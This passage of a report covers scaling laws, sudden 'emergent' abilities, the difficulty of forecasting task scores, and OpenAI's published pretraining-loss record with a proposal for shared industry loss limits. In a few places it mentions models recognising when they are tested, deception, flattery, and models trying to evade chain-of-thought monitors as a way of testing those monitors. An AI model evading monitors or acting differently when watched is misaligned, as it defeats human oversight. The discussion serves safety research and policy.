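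*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes a model with 410 million parameters whose probability of giving the correct answer stayed near zero for most of training, then rose to about 0.6 within a short interval. During that interval, the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of two components, called heads, from a later checkpoint into an earlier one, the earlier model gained most of the improvement at once. The paper therefore calls learning these patterns a bottleneck. A larger model has more heads that could learn the right pattern, which would explain why it tends to succeed sooner.

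In the quantization model, networks also gain abilities in sudden steps, but the order depends on how often each ability is useful, not on chance. The Pythia results suggest that even if we knew those frequencies accurately, we could predict only the likely time of each step.

### When the loss can stand in for ability

These findings are compatible, because Xia and Du measured broad scores while Zhao and the Pythia researchers looked at single skills. Suppose there are 100 independent skills and that, at a certain loss, a model has an even chance of having learned each. Most models with that loss will have between 40 and 60 of the skills, so their average scores will be similar. But any two of them will differ, on average, on 50 skills. Real skills are not independent, and models probably don't have an even chance of having learned most of them at any one loss, but a weaker form of the effect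 should still occur.

The loss is therefore a good substitute for ability when developers compare base models trained on the same data, by similar methods, using scores that combine many questions. To forecast a score from a forecast of the loss, they also need the curve that relates the two, including any threshold. For a single skill near the point where models begin to learn it, they can forecast only a probability, and they would need several training runs to estimate it.

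### Why this does not extend to dispositions

None of these experiments measured a disposition, such as a tendency to flatter. Nearly all of their tests have correct answers, and human text contains enough correct answers that learning to predict it also helps a model give them. Learning to predict text has no such connection to flattery, because a base model has to predict both flatterers and blunt critics.

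The closest parallel is another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which small models learned to turn English statements into questions. To turn "the dog that has barked is tired" into a question, a speaker moves "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A model that moved the first auxiliary verb would move "has" instead. The question examples in the training data fitted both rules, so they didn't show which one was correct. When the researchers tested six-layer models on sentences where the rules disagree, most seeds followed the English rule every time, and some never did. Both groups could form questions, but they behaved differently in cases that the training examples didn't settle.

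Post-training further weakens the connection between loss and behavior, because developers train the model on new data, and loss can then stop predicting ability even on ordinary tests.

Some dispositions may still vary smoothly with the loss, but a developer would have to measure them directly and with more than one seed. If a harmful tendency appears in one in ten training runs, whatever the model's size, a series of five models with one seed each has a 59% chance of not showing it.

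## Sudden abilities and the forecasting of task scores

Some test scores that developers try to forecast stay at chance over a wide range of model sizes and then climb steeply. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether this climb reflects a sudden change in the models or results from the scoring method. The answer matters for forecasting because developers cannot extrapolate the climb from a flat score.

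### Abilities absent from smaller models

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody can predict an emergent ability just by extending the smaller models' scores. Many of their cases come from few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples of a task and the model has to solve the next one. They counted such an ability as emergent when a family of models did no better than guessing up to some size and much better beyond it. The table lists some of their cases, with the scale at which scores rose.

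| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
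| Telling word meanings apart (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Solving word problems better by writing out the reasoning | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |

LaMDA and PaLM are Google models. The last row lists the scale below which prompting LaMDA to reason step by step gave no better results than asking for the answer directly.

People can easily misread a score that stays flat as models grow, as happened with Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance after seeing one solved example. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without any such change.

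These thresholds also depend on how developers train the models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while the largest LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) models did not, even though they took more compute to train. Wei and colleagues suspect that better data and some design differences were responsible, but testing each difference separately would have cost too much. Developers who change how they train models therefore cannot rely on thresholds measured before the change.

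### All-or-nothing scoring

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that many of the jumps come from scoring rules that give no credit for partly correct answers. If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
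|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Raising the accuracy on each part of an answer from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two errors from the average answer but leaves the all-or-nothing score close to zero, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one error and increases the score by more than 50 percentage points.

The same calculation connects the score to the loss. If the loss on each token of the answer is ℓ, the model gives each correct token a probability of e^(−ℓ). The chance of getting all T tokens right is then

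score = e^(−T × ℓ)

which means that −log(score) = T × ℓ. If ℓ falls as a power law, −log(score) falls as a power law with the same exponent, however abruptly the score itself seems to rise. OpenAI's formula for forecasting GPT-4's coding results has this form.

Testers have to measure very low success rates to use the formula. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 gets about one answer in a thousand entirely right. On a test with 200 questions, it has an 82% chance of scoring zero and appearing wholly incapable.

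Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having GPT-3 models of four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. For answers with four or five digits, the share of fully correct answers jumped with model size. They then scored the same answers by the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct them, and the improvement became gradual. When they used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on the original all-or-nothing score.

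Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at abilities that earlier work had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench. More than 92% of these appeared under two of the benchmark's 39 preferred scoring rules, which were exact match with the right answer and choosing the right option from a list. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, and researchers had tested about ten model families on it, so some jumps could also have occurred by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps deliberately. In one experiment, networks that recognise handwritten digits improved gradually with size, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when a network had to classify a whole set of digits correctly to get any credit.

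A sharp rise in an all-or-nothing score is therefore weak evidence of a sharp change inside the model. The experiments provide less evidence about forecasting, because the arithmetic tests covered only four model sizes, with a 26-fold gap below the largest, and almost any steady improvement looks smooth with so few points. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities are mirages, and they do not deny that language models can have such abilities.

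### Jumps that remain

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in models whose scores were still flat. But they could not predict from this improvement at what scale the scores would rise. They also pointed out that jumps occur in classification tasks, where the answer is not a long string that one error could spoil.

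Schaeffer and colleagues argue that multiple-choice tests also have a threshold, because a model gets credit only if the right option is its most probable one. When they rescored the LaMDA models with the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, the jumps disappeared. However, Du and colleagues found a loss threshold on MMLU and a Chinese exam test that remained when they used the Brier score. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes jumps of both kinds.

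Partial credit can be misleading as well. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so a model can learn to get it right long before it can multiply. Its answers then need fewer corrections, but they are still wrong. A gradual curve may reflect progress on the easy parts of a task, and the hard part may not improve at the same pace.

People often need the whole answer to be correct. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number does not reach the intended recipient, and an attacker who completes only nine of the ten steps of a break-in fails. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best measure depends on what people want. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think their paper fully dispelled the idea of emergence, and *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness as contested in 2026.

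Researchers also use the word "emergent" in different ways. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some studies call an ability emergent when developers did not explicitly train the model for it, even if it appears gradually. Forecasting depends more on whether something measurable changes in small models before the ability appears, and whether anyone knows how to convert that change into a score. People can make that conversion reasonably well for four-digit addition, but not for breaking into a computer.

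### Wrong options on multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice questions look easier to forecast, since the model only has to prefer the right option to a few others. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, investigated why they are still difficult. They tested five families of open models on a range of well-known benchmarks, and followed each question through the steps that turn a model's output into a score:

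1. The model gives the correct answer a log-probability, compared with everything else it could have written.
2. The tester converts this into an ordinary probability.
3. The tester divides it by the total probability of the listed options, which gives the correct option's share.
4. The question counts as correct if this share is larger than that of every other option.

At each step, the researchers measured how closely the result for each question followed training compute. On ARC-Challenge, the set of science questions that Meta used for its Llama 3 forecast, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at step 1. Step 2 didn't change the correlations, because the researchers used a measure that depends only on how the models rank. After step 3, only about 40% of the questions were above 0.75, and step 4 weakened the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

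Step 3 causes trouble because it brings in the wrong options. The following table uses invented numbers for a question with four options.

| Model | Correct option | Most tempting wrong option | Other two together | Correct option's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% | Right |
| Medium | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 40% | Wrong |
| Large | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 63% | Right |

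The probability of the correct option rises steadily with model size. The medium model still gets the question wrong because it has also learned that the tempting wrong option is plausible. To forecast the result, a developer would also have to forecast the probabilities of these particular wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues think scaling laws for wrong options may be possible.

This finding qualifies the argument for continuous scores that three of the researchers had made a year earlier. The Brier score is continuous, but it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, and it followed compute no better than the share in step 3 did.

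Averaging smooths out some of these fluctuations, as it does for the loss. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, in which results combined across dozens of benchmarks followed clearer trends than individual tasks did.

### How often a task follows a clean trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the 46 individual tasks from Gadre's study. They looked for tasks on which the score follows a simple function of the loss x, such as

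score = a × e^(c × x) + b

where a, b and c are fitted constants. If c is known, the score is a straight line when plotted against e^(c × x), so a developer can extend it easily. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, fitted this pattern closely. On the others, scores fell with scale, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose steeply.

The trend also depended on the text that researchers used to measure the loss, even when the models and their scores stayed the same. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured the loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 appeared much better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the same change of text reversed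 which collection looked better.

Lourie and colleagues then compared ten tasks that appeared in both Gadre's study and a second one, and found noticeably different trends for three of them. Scores on CommonsenseQA followed a clean curve in the second study but changed direction in Gadre's, which offered fewer answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

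The 39% measures how often curves fit finished models. A curve that fits well can still extrapolate badly, so the figure is not a success rate for forecasts. On the other hand, some tasks without a clean trend might show one over a wider range of models, as BoolQ did. Lourie and colleagues say better methods may overcome these difficulties, much as training neural networks was once notoriously difficult and became routine. For now, they advise developers to check that a task follows a predictable trend in their own setting before relying on it.

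### Scores that fall before they rise

Researchers use the term "inverse scaling" when larger models do worse on a task. The Inverse Scaling Prize collected such tasks, including Hindsight Neglect, on which GPT-4 reversed the earlier decline. Such a reversal makes the curve of score against scale U-shaped.

A task can produce a U-shaped curve if it contains an easier task with a different answer. For example, a test might ask whether each of a set of bets was a good one, when all the good bets lost and all the bad ones won. A model that can use neither the odds nor the outcomes guesses and scores about 50%. A somewhat better model judges each bet by its outcome and gets nearly every question wrong. A still better one works out the odds and gets nearly every question right. The score falls from 50% to almost zero and then rises to almost 100%, although each model is more capable than the last.

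TruthfulQA may be a real example of a task on which scores fall and then rise as models grow. Its designers chose questions that GPT-3 tended to get wrong, and larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat common human falsehoods, which makes sense for models trained to predict what people write. But on a multiple-choice version, DeepMind's largest Gopher model scored more than 20% above chance, while the small Gopher models did no better than guessing. These results come from different model families and test formats, so they do not form a single U-shaped curve. Still, someone who extended the GPT-3 trend to other large models would have expected them to keep getting worse.

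A U-shaped curve in task scores can mislead a forecaster more than a flat one, because the early trend is clear and points the wrong way. If successive models get worse at a dangerous task, a developer might conclude that the next one will be safe, when it could be the first to learn the task properly.

Ordinary measures of error can also change direction. In double descent, a network's error on unseen examples rises for a while as the network grows, then falls again. A simple power law cannot describe this because it either only rises or only falls.

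### Power laws with breaks

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a more flexible formula. It joins several power laws together, and they call each change from one to the next a break. With one break, the formula is

y = a + b × x^(−α) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−δ × f)

Here y is the error or loss, x is the quantity that grows, such as compute or data, and a corresponds to the irreducible loss. The break is at x = d. When x is far below d, the expression in brackets is close to 1, so the reducible part of y falls with exponent α. When x is far above d, the 1 in the brackets is negligible and the last factor is approximately (x/d)^(−δ), so the exponent becomes α + δ. If δ is negative enough, the curve turns upwards after the break. A smaller f makes the break sharper.

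Caballero and colleagues fitted the broken law to the smaller-scale part of many published curves and used it to predict the rest. It extrapolated better than four simpler formulas on 50 of 72 image-classification tasks and 15 of 20 language tasks. But even the best formula for a task was not always accurate, and on a few image tasks the broken law had a typical error of about 20% and did worse than the simpler formulas.

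They also forecast scores directly from model size, without using the loss. For several tasks, they fitted the published scores of the seven smaller GPT-3 models and accurately predicted the score of the largest, which was more than ten times the size of the next largest. They caution that on many other tasks, results vary so much between training runs that seven models are far too few.

### Why points before a sharp break are not enough

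The formula shows why a break can be invisible in advance. When a = 0, b = 1, α = 0 and δ = 2, the error starts at 1, stays flat before the break, and falls as 1/x² well after it.

| Scale, as a multiple of the break | Error with a sharp break (f = 0.1) | Error with a gradual break (f = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0000 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.9998 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

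If the break is gradual, the error has already fallen by 17% at a tenth of the break's scale, so a developer has a trend to extrapolate. If the break is sharp, the error has fallen by only 0.02% at half the break's scale, and ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide that. Measurements up to that point would look the same if the break were ten times further away or did not exist.

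Caballero and colleagues found the same problem when they trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers. They used between 144 and 1,008 training examples and averaged more than 1,000 runs for each dataset size. The break in the curve came at about 415 examples. They could extrapolate the curve accurately only if their fit included runs with at least 720 examples, well past the break.

To test whether noise was the cause, they generated noise-free points from the fitted formula, as if they had averaged infinitely many runs. They still needed points up to about 415 examples. Mathematically, exact values from any stretch of such a curve would determine its constants, but a sharp break's effect on the curve shrinks very quickly with distance from the break. In the table's example, the effect at a tenth of the break's scale is about two parts in a hundred billion, which is too small to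 measure in practice.

Even when the data extend past one break, Caballero and colleagues know of no way to extrapolate past another sharp break far beyond the largest model. A forecast for the next tenfold increase in scale is therefore reliable only if there is no such break in that range.

This is compatible with the argument about scoring. Caballero and colleagues count any curve with at least one break as emergent, and all-or-nothing scoring can produce a curve that appears to have a break even when the loss follows a single power law. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accept that both explanations could be right, for different abilities. A better score can remove a break caused by the scoring, but not one caused by the way networks learn.

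### Several inputs and ranges of forecasts

Developers usually change several things at once, so *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extended the formula to several inputs, which can include model size, amount of data, number of training steps and settings such as the learning rate. The extended formula has terms for the limit that each input imposes when the others are plentiful, for overfitting, for settings that are too high, and for the score of a model that guesses. It extrapolated better than the alternatives on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. On the loss data from Hoffmann's experiments, its error was less than a quarter of that of Hoffmann's own formula.

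Caballero and colleagues also tried the formula on a task in which a network has to learn that an answer depends on 4 particular bits out of 40. The network's loss did not visibly improve for the first few hundred training steps, yet the formula accurately extrapolated the later improvement. In a noise-free simulation, some of the fitted points had to lie close to each break, the same limit as in 2022.

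However, a developer may be able to get close to a break at lower cost. With several inputs, a break is a boundary that runs through many combinations of model size, data and training time, so a developer might reach it by training a small model for a long time instead of using a large one. This works only if longer training can make up for smaller size on that task, and the developer still has to reach the boundary at some combination of these inputs.

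A single fitted curve also doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) replaces the usual curve fitting with a learned predictor. Networks of this type train on many artificial datasets, then estimate how probable different continuations of a new dataset are. A wide range of continuations is more informative than a single line when the measurements stop before a possible break. But the range depends on the artificial curves the designers chose. If sharp breaks are rare among those curves, the predictor will treat them as unlikely in real models too.

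In 2022, Caballero and colleagues hoped that broken scaling laws would help people avoid unpleasant surprises by forecasting new abilities and behaviours such as deception. They also noted that their method can require many expensive training runs, so organisations with the most compute might be best able to forecast. For a dangerous ability with a sharp break, even those organisations would have to train models close to the break before they could detect it. They could limit the surprise by increasing scale in small steps and testing after each one, so that the first model past the break is only slightly past it.

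## OpenAI's published loss record and the proposal for shared limits

Developers who want to scale up in small steps need a way to measure each step, and OpenAI has proposed using the loss. On 22 November 2026 the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of its base models since GPT-3.5 in a post called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that developers should agree on a loss that none of them will go below until they can monitor their models better. AI companies usually keep such figures secret, and Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them helps competitors see where OpenAI stands.

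### The measurements

OpenAI tested each base model on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of the training text. The Hindustan Times describes this code as a fixed snapshot, so every model had to predict the same text. The post gives the results as log-perplexity, another name for the loss. The conversion to perplexity below assumes natural logarithms, as does the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) when explaining the chart in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

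| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model or ability, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4, productive step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.80 | below 2.23 | New abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further abilities that nobody can name yet |

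Code is more predictable than most prose, so these losses are far below Chinchilla's 1.9 and can't be compared with it. The loss fell by only 0.23 from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to the model that solved open mathematics problems. Over the same period, the geometric mean probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

Pachocki thinks that pretraining creates a model's abilities and that later methods, such as prompting and reinforcement learning, mostly draw them out. He prefers the loss to benchmarks because the benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, and most current ones would be pointless to run on GPT-2.

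OpenAI's chief scientist also stresses that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these losses. Yudkowsky replied that nobody had predicted the loss at which each ability would appear, an objection he had made to trend lines years before. The two now agree on the facts. Ganguli and colleagues described the same facts in 2022, and OpenAI's record adds numbers from a leading developer.

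### Loss against time

The chart plots loss against each model's date, and the line bends sharply. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight segments to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI published figures for 13 models, and a line with one bend has four adjustable numbers, so the slope after the bend is estimated from few points.

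The bend is weak evidence about scaling laws because the horizontal axis is time. Even if the loss had followed a perfect power law in compute throughout, it would have stayed flat while OpenAI was not successfully training larger base models, and dropped once it succeeded. Raschka would like to see the loss plotted against training compute instead. That plot could test the law, but OpenAI has not released the compute figures.

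The leading mundane explanation is that progress stalled and then caught up. In a reply to METR in *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used computing capacity it already had for several larger runs. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, only that other explanations have to be more convincing.

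Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. But he says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models, and he thinks a rapid series of AI-made advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

Any forecast depends on which explanation is right. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the recent rate and almost three years at the earlier one. If the recent rate came from using up a backlog, it should fall when the backlog is gone, but if it came from AI improving AI, it might not.

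### Tokenizers and training data

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o's has about 200,000. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict.

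Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and a model's loss is 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If the new tokenizer produces 950 tokens and the new model predicts the whole file equally well, its loss is 910/950, or about 0.96 per token. An uncorrected change of tokenizer would make later models look worse than they are. It might hide some progress after GPT-4, but it would not produce the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the file, instead of the number of tokens, removes the problem.

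Mowshowitz passes on a broader worry from Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about the limits of scaling, that the shape of the whole graph may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible, since OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount of data. The small test set is probably the lesser problem. It makes each loss uncertain, but all the models are tested on the same text, so much of the error cancels in comparisons between them.

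Changes in the training data do not cancel. Adding more code to the training mixture usually lowers the loss on code, whatever happens to the model's knowledge of chemistry. Pachocki concedes that loss on code is a poor proxy for the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they were trained on. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on collections of text from different years. They judged that loss on any fixed dataset could not rank these models, so they used benchmark scores. Experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues support their caution, because the training data changed the relation between losses on different texts more than anything else did. If OpenAI also published a curve for the same models on ordinary prose, it would show how much of the fall in loss is specific to code.

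### Abilities matched to losses afterwards

Even if every number on the chart is exact, it covers only one company's models, and OpenAI matched the abilities to the losses after seeing both. Any other quantity that changed steadily between 2022 and 2026 would put most of the models in a similar order. A chart that matched the same abilities to release dates, for example, would look just as convincing. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics results but asks how much of the correlation comes from everything improving at once.

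By Mowshowitz's reading, the loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, which helps separate changes in the loss from the passage of time. The later model was still far more capable because of post-training and the move to reasoning models, so large gains did not require a lower pretraining loss. Pachocki lists this among the limits of his measure, since step-by-step reasoning drastically increases abilities without changing the loss.

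It is harder to tell whether a lower loss is sufficient. The model with a loss of 0.76 that began to solve open problems replaced an earlier one in OpenAI's tests, and the two may have differed in post-training as well as in loss. A cleaner experiment would give two base models with different losses the same post-training and reasoning time, then test them on the same problems. OpenAI could run this experiment, and it would be more informative than several more points on the chart.

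A model's loss can also fall just because the model becomes more confident in correct answers it already gives. If it raises its probability for the correct token from 0.6 to 0.9, its loss on that token falls from 0.51 to 0.11, but its answer stays the same because that token was already its first choice. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers also say a low score does not prove accuracy.

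Pachocki did state his expectation for the range from 0.68 to 0.70 in advance, but it is a weak test because he does not say which abilities will appear, and almost any impressive new one would count. He also expects, more specifically, that in this range current methods of auditing a model's alignment will work less well and models will more often recognise when someone is testing or training them. Researchers could register measures of both now and check them when a model reaches that range.

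### The unknown floor

No one knows the irreducible loss on OpenAI's code. Pachocki expects that as models approach it, the loss will fall more slowly and each small improvement will correspond to a larger increase in intelligence. Under a power law, the compute needed to lower the loss by a given amount depends heavily on the irreducible loss. The next table shows this for a drop from 0.76 to 0.70, using an exponent of 0.1 for compute, as in the invented example at the start of this report.

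| Assumed irreducible loss | Share of the reducible part removed | Compute needed for the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 17% | 6 times |
| 0.50 | 23% | 14 times |
| 0.60 | 38% | 110 times |
| 0.65 | 55% | 2,700 times |

The same reduction in loss could take a routine or an enormous increase in compute, depending on where the loss's floor is. Better methods can replace some of that compute, but they would have to achieve the same reduction. Besiroglu and colleagues' reanalysis of Chinchilla suggests the floor can be hard to estimate, since two fits with very similar predictions of the loss differed much more in their estimates of its floor.

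### Microsoft's figure and the silence of others

Microsoft responded with a figure for its own base model, MAI-2 Base. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, reported that the model has a log-perplexity of 0.819 (a perplexity of 2.27) on OpenAI's test set. Suleyman puts it in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the code, and its model uses OpenAI's tokenizer, so the figures are directly comparable in that respect.

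Suleyman calls the access a special case, and says that other companies would need different test sets and might have to report bits per byte, the tokenizer correction described above. For now, MAI-2 Base is more useful for a possible experiment than as evidence. If it and the GPT-5.6 Sol base model received the same post-training and then showed similar abilities, that would be the first public sign at this scale that the relation between loss and ability holds across companies.

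As of 30 November, Mowshowitz was still calling on Anthropic and Google to publish their models' losses. He would at first accept figures that can't be compared between companies, because the most informative part is how loss changes within one family of models. Anthropic has said that it prefers to test capabilities directly. Mowshowitz suggests another reason it has not published them, which is that Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public and securities law restricts what it can disclose until 14 December.

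### What a limit on the loss would require

Pachocki proposes common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, and further limits would follow. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models and to attack each other's safety arguments before anyone uses the models.

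Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the proposal. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common* reports that he linked it to the White House Accord, a voluntary AI safety agreement that six companies had signed in September. The proposal doesn't specify a first limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that it also doesn't specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it.

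A limit on loss works only if models whose loss stays above it are acceptably safe, whatever their developers do after pretraining. OpenAI's record is evidence against this. A 2023 agreement to stay near GPT-4's loss would have ruled out the larger GPT-4.5 but allowed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. The proposal would therefore have to rely heavily on the "other measurements", which Pachocki does not specify.

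Models from different developers would also need to be about equally dangerous at the same loss. Code is a reasonable text for tracking skill at breaking into computers, but a model trained mainly on biology could have a high loss on code and still be dangerous. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that the loss does not closely track autonomy or the misuse of tools, and that nobody can use it to predict what a system will do with access to other software. He would instead test models in isolated environments, including whether they respect the limits of their permissions. His objection is strongest for dispositions, since a developer can change how a model behaves without changing its pretraining.

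A limit would also change developers' incentives. They normally want a low loss, which keeps the measurement fairly honest. A developer close to the limit would want a high loss, and could get it by leaving code that resembles the test set out of the training data. An outside examiner would need several secret test texts, some knowledge of the training mixture, and access to the base model.

Loss has a practical advantage over tests of ability because developers can forecast it, read it throughout a run, and stop before they reach the limit. At a loss of 0.70, Marin's forecast errors of 0.2% and 1% would amount to 0.0014 and 0.007, both well below the width of Pachocki's range.

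### Comparison with the EU's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act already uses a threshold that does not depend on any test of ability. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches that threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, by the six-operations rule. Training Meta's Llama 3 flagship took almost four times the threshold amount.

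Compute is easier to define than loss. A developer can calculate it before a run starts, without a test set or a tokenizer, and the Act's count can include post-training, which the pretraining loss leaves out. Compute's weakness is that the same amount produces a more capable model each year. Patel and Han estimate that between 2019 and 2025 better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, 2025 methods needed about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to match what 2019 methods would have achieved with 10^25. Their largest runs used a million times less compute than the EU threshold, so the gain at that scale could be quite different, but efficiency almost certainly improved there too.

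The loss reflects such gains in efficiency, at least those that help with the test text. For this reason, a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally, considers the loss a much better basis for pacing than compute, but doubts that it is exactly the right one. The loss would also reflect improvements that AI systems had made to pretraining, the acceleration Pachocki fears most.

The two thresholds also have different consequences. A developer whose model crosses the EU threshold takes on duties, such as evaluating the model, reducing serious risks and reporting incidents, but may argue that the model does not deserve the classification. Crossing Pachocki's threshold would break a commitment to stop. A rough proxy is tolerable when a false alarm leads to some paperwork and testing, but it is harder to defend when it halts a company's main project, especially if a competitor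 that has not signed the commitment continues.

### Unpredictability as a reason for a limit

One can accept nearly all these objections and still favour a limit, because Pachocki's case rests on nobody knowing what happens at 0.70. Lower losses have repeatedly come with abilities that no one foresaw. Testers can only look for abilities they have thought of, and safeguards take time to build. If developers wait until they have identified a dangerous ability, the model that has it already exists. They can measure the loss before then, so they should agree to stop at some value until their safeguards have caught up.

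The argument answers the complaint that no one has shown 0.70 to be dangerous, but it doesn't favour 0.70 over 0.73 or 0.66. If no one can say where the next dangerous ability lies, it may lie above the limit, where developers would continue freely. The same reasoning would have justified a halt just before GPT-4, which most people would now think premature. It more directly supports limiting the size of each step, with thorough testing in between and smaller steps as the loss nears its floor. A specific number is still useful for coordination, because companies can more easily check whether a rival has kept to 0.70 than whether it has been careful.

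The milestone is the harder part, because developers would test a new monitoring method on the models they have and then rely on it for models below the limit, whose abilities they cannot forecast. Pachocki expects today's auditing methods to degrade in that range, and a new method that works at a loss of 0.76 could degrade too. To justify going further, developers would need evidence that the monitor keeps working as models improve. They could, for example, test it on a series of models with falling losses and have each model try to evade it.

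## Capability gains from training after pretraining

GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same pretraining loss, and much of the gain in ability between them came from post-training. To forecast such a gain, a developer would have to know how much post-training improves a given base model and whether that improvement follows its own scaling law.

### Training for a different goal

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in text people wrote, including their mistakes. Fine-tuning uses the same next-token loss on a small set of chosen texts. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model for its own answers. Both methods shift the model's predictions away from ordinary text, so its loss on that text can rise even as it gets better at tasks.

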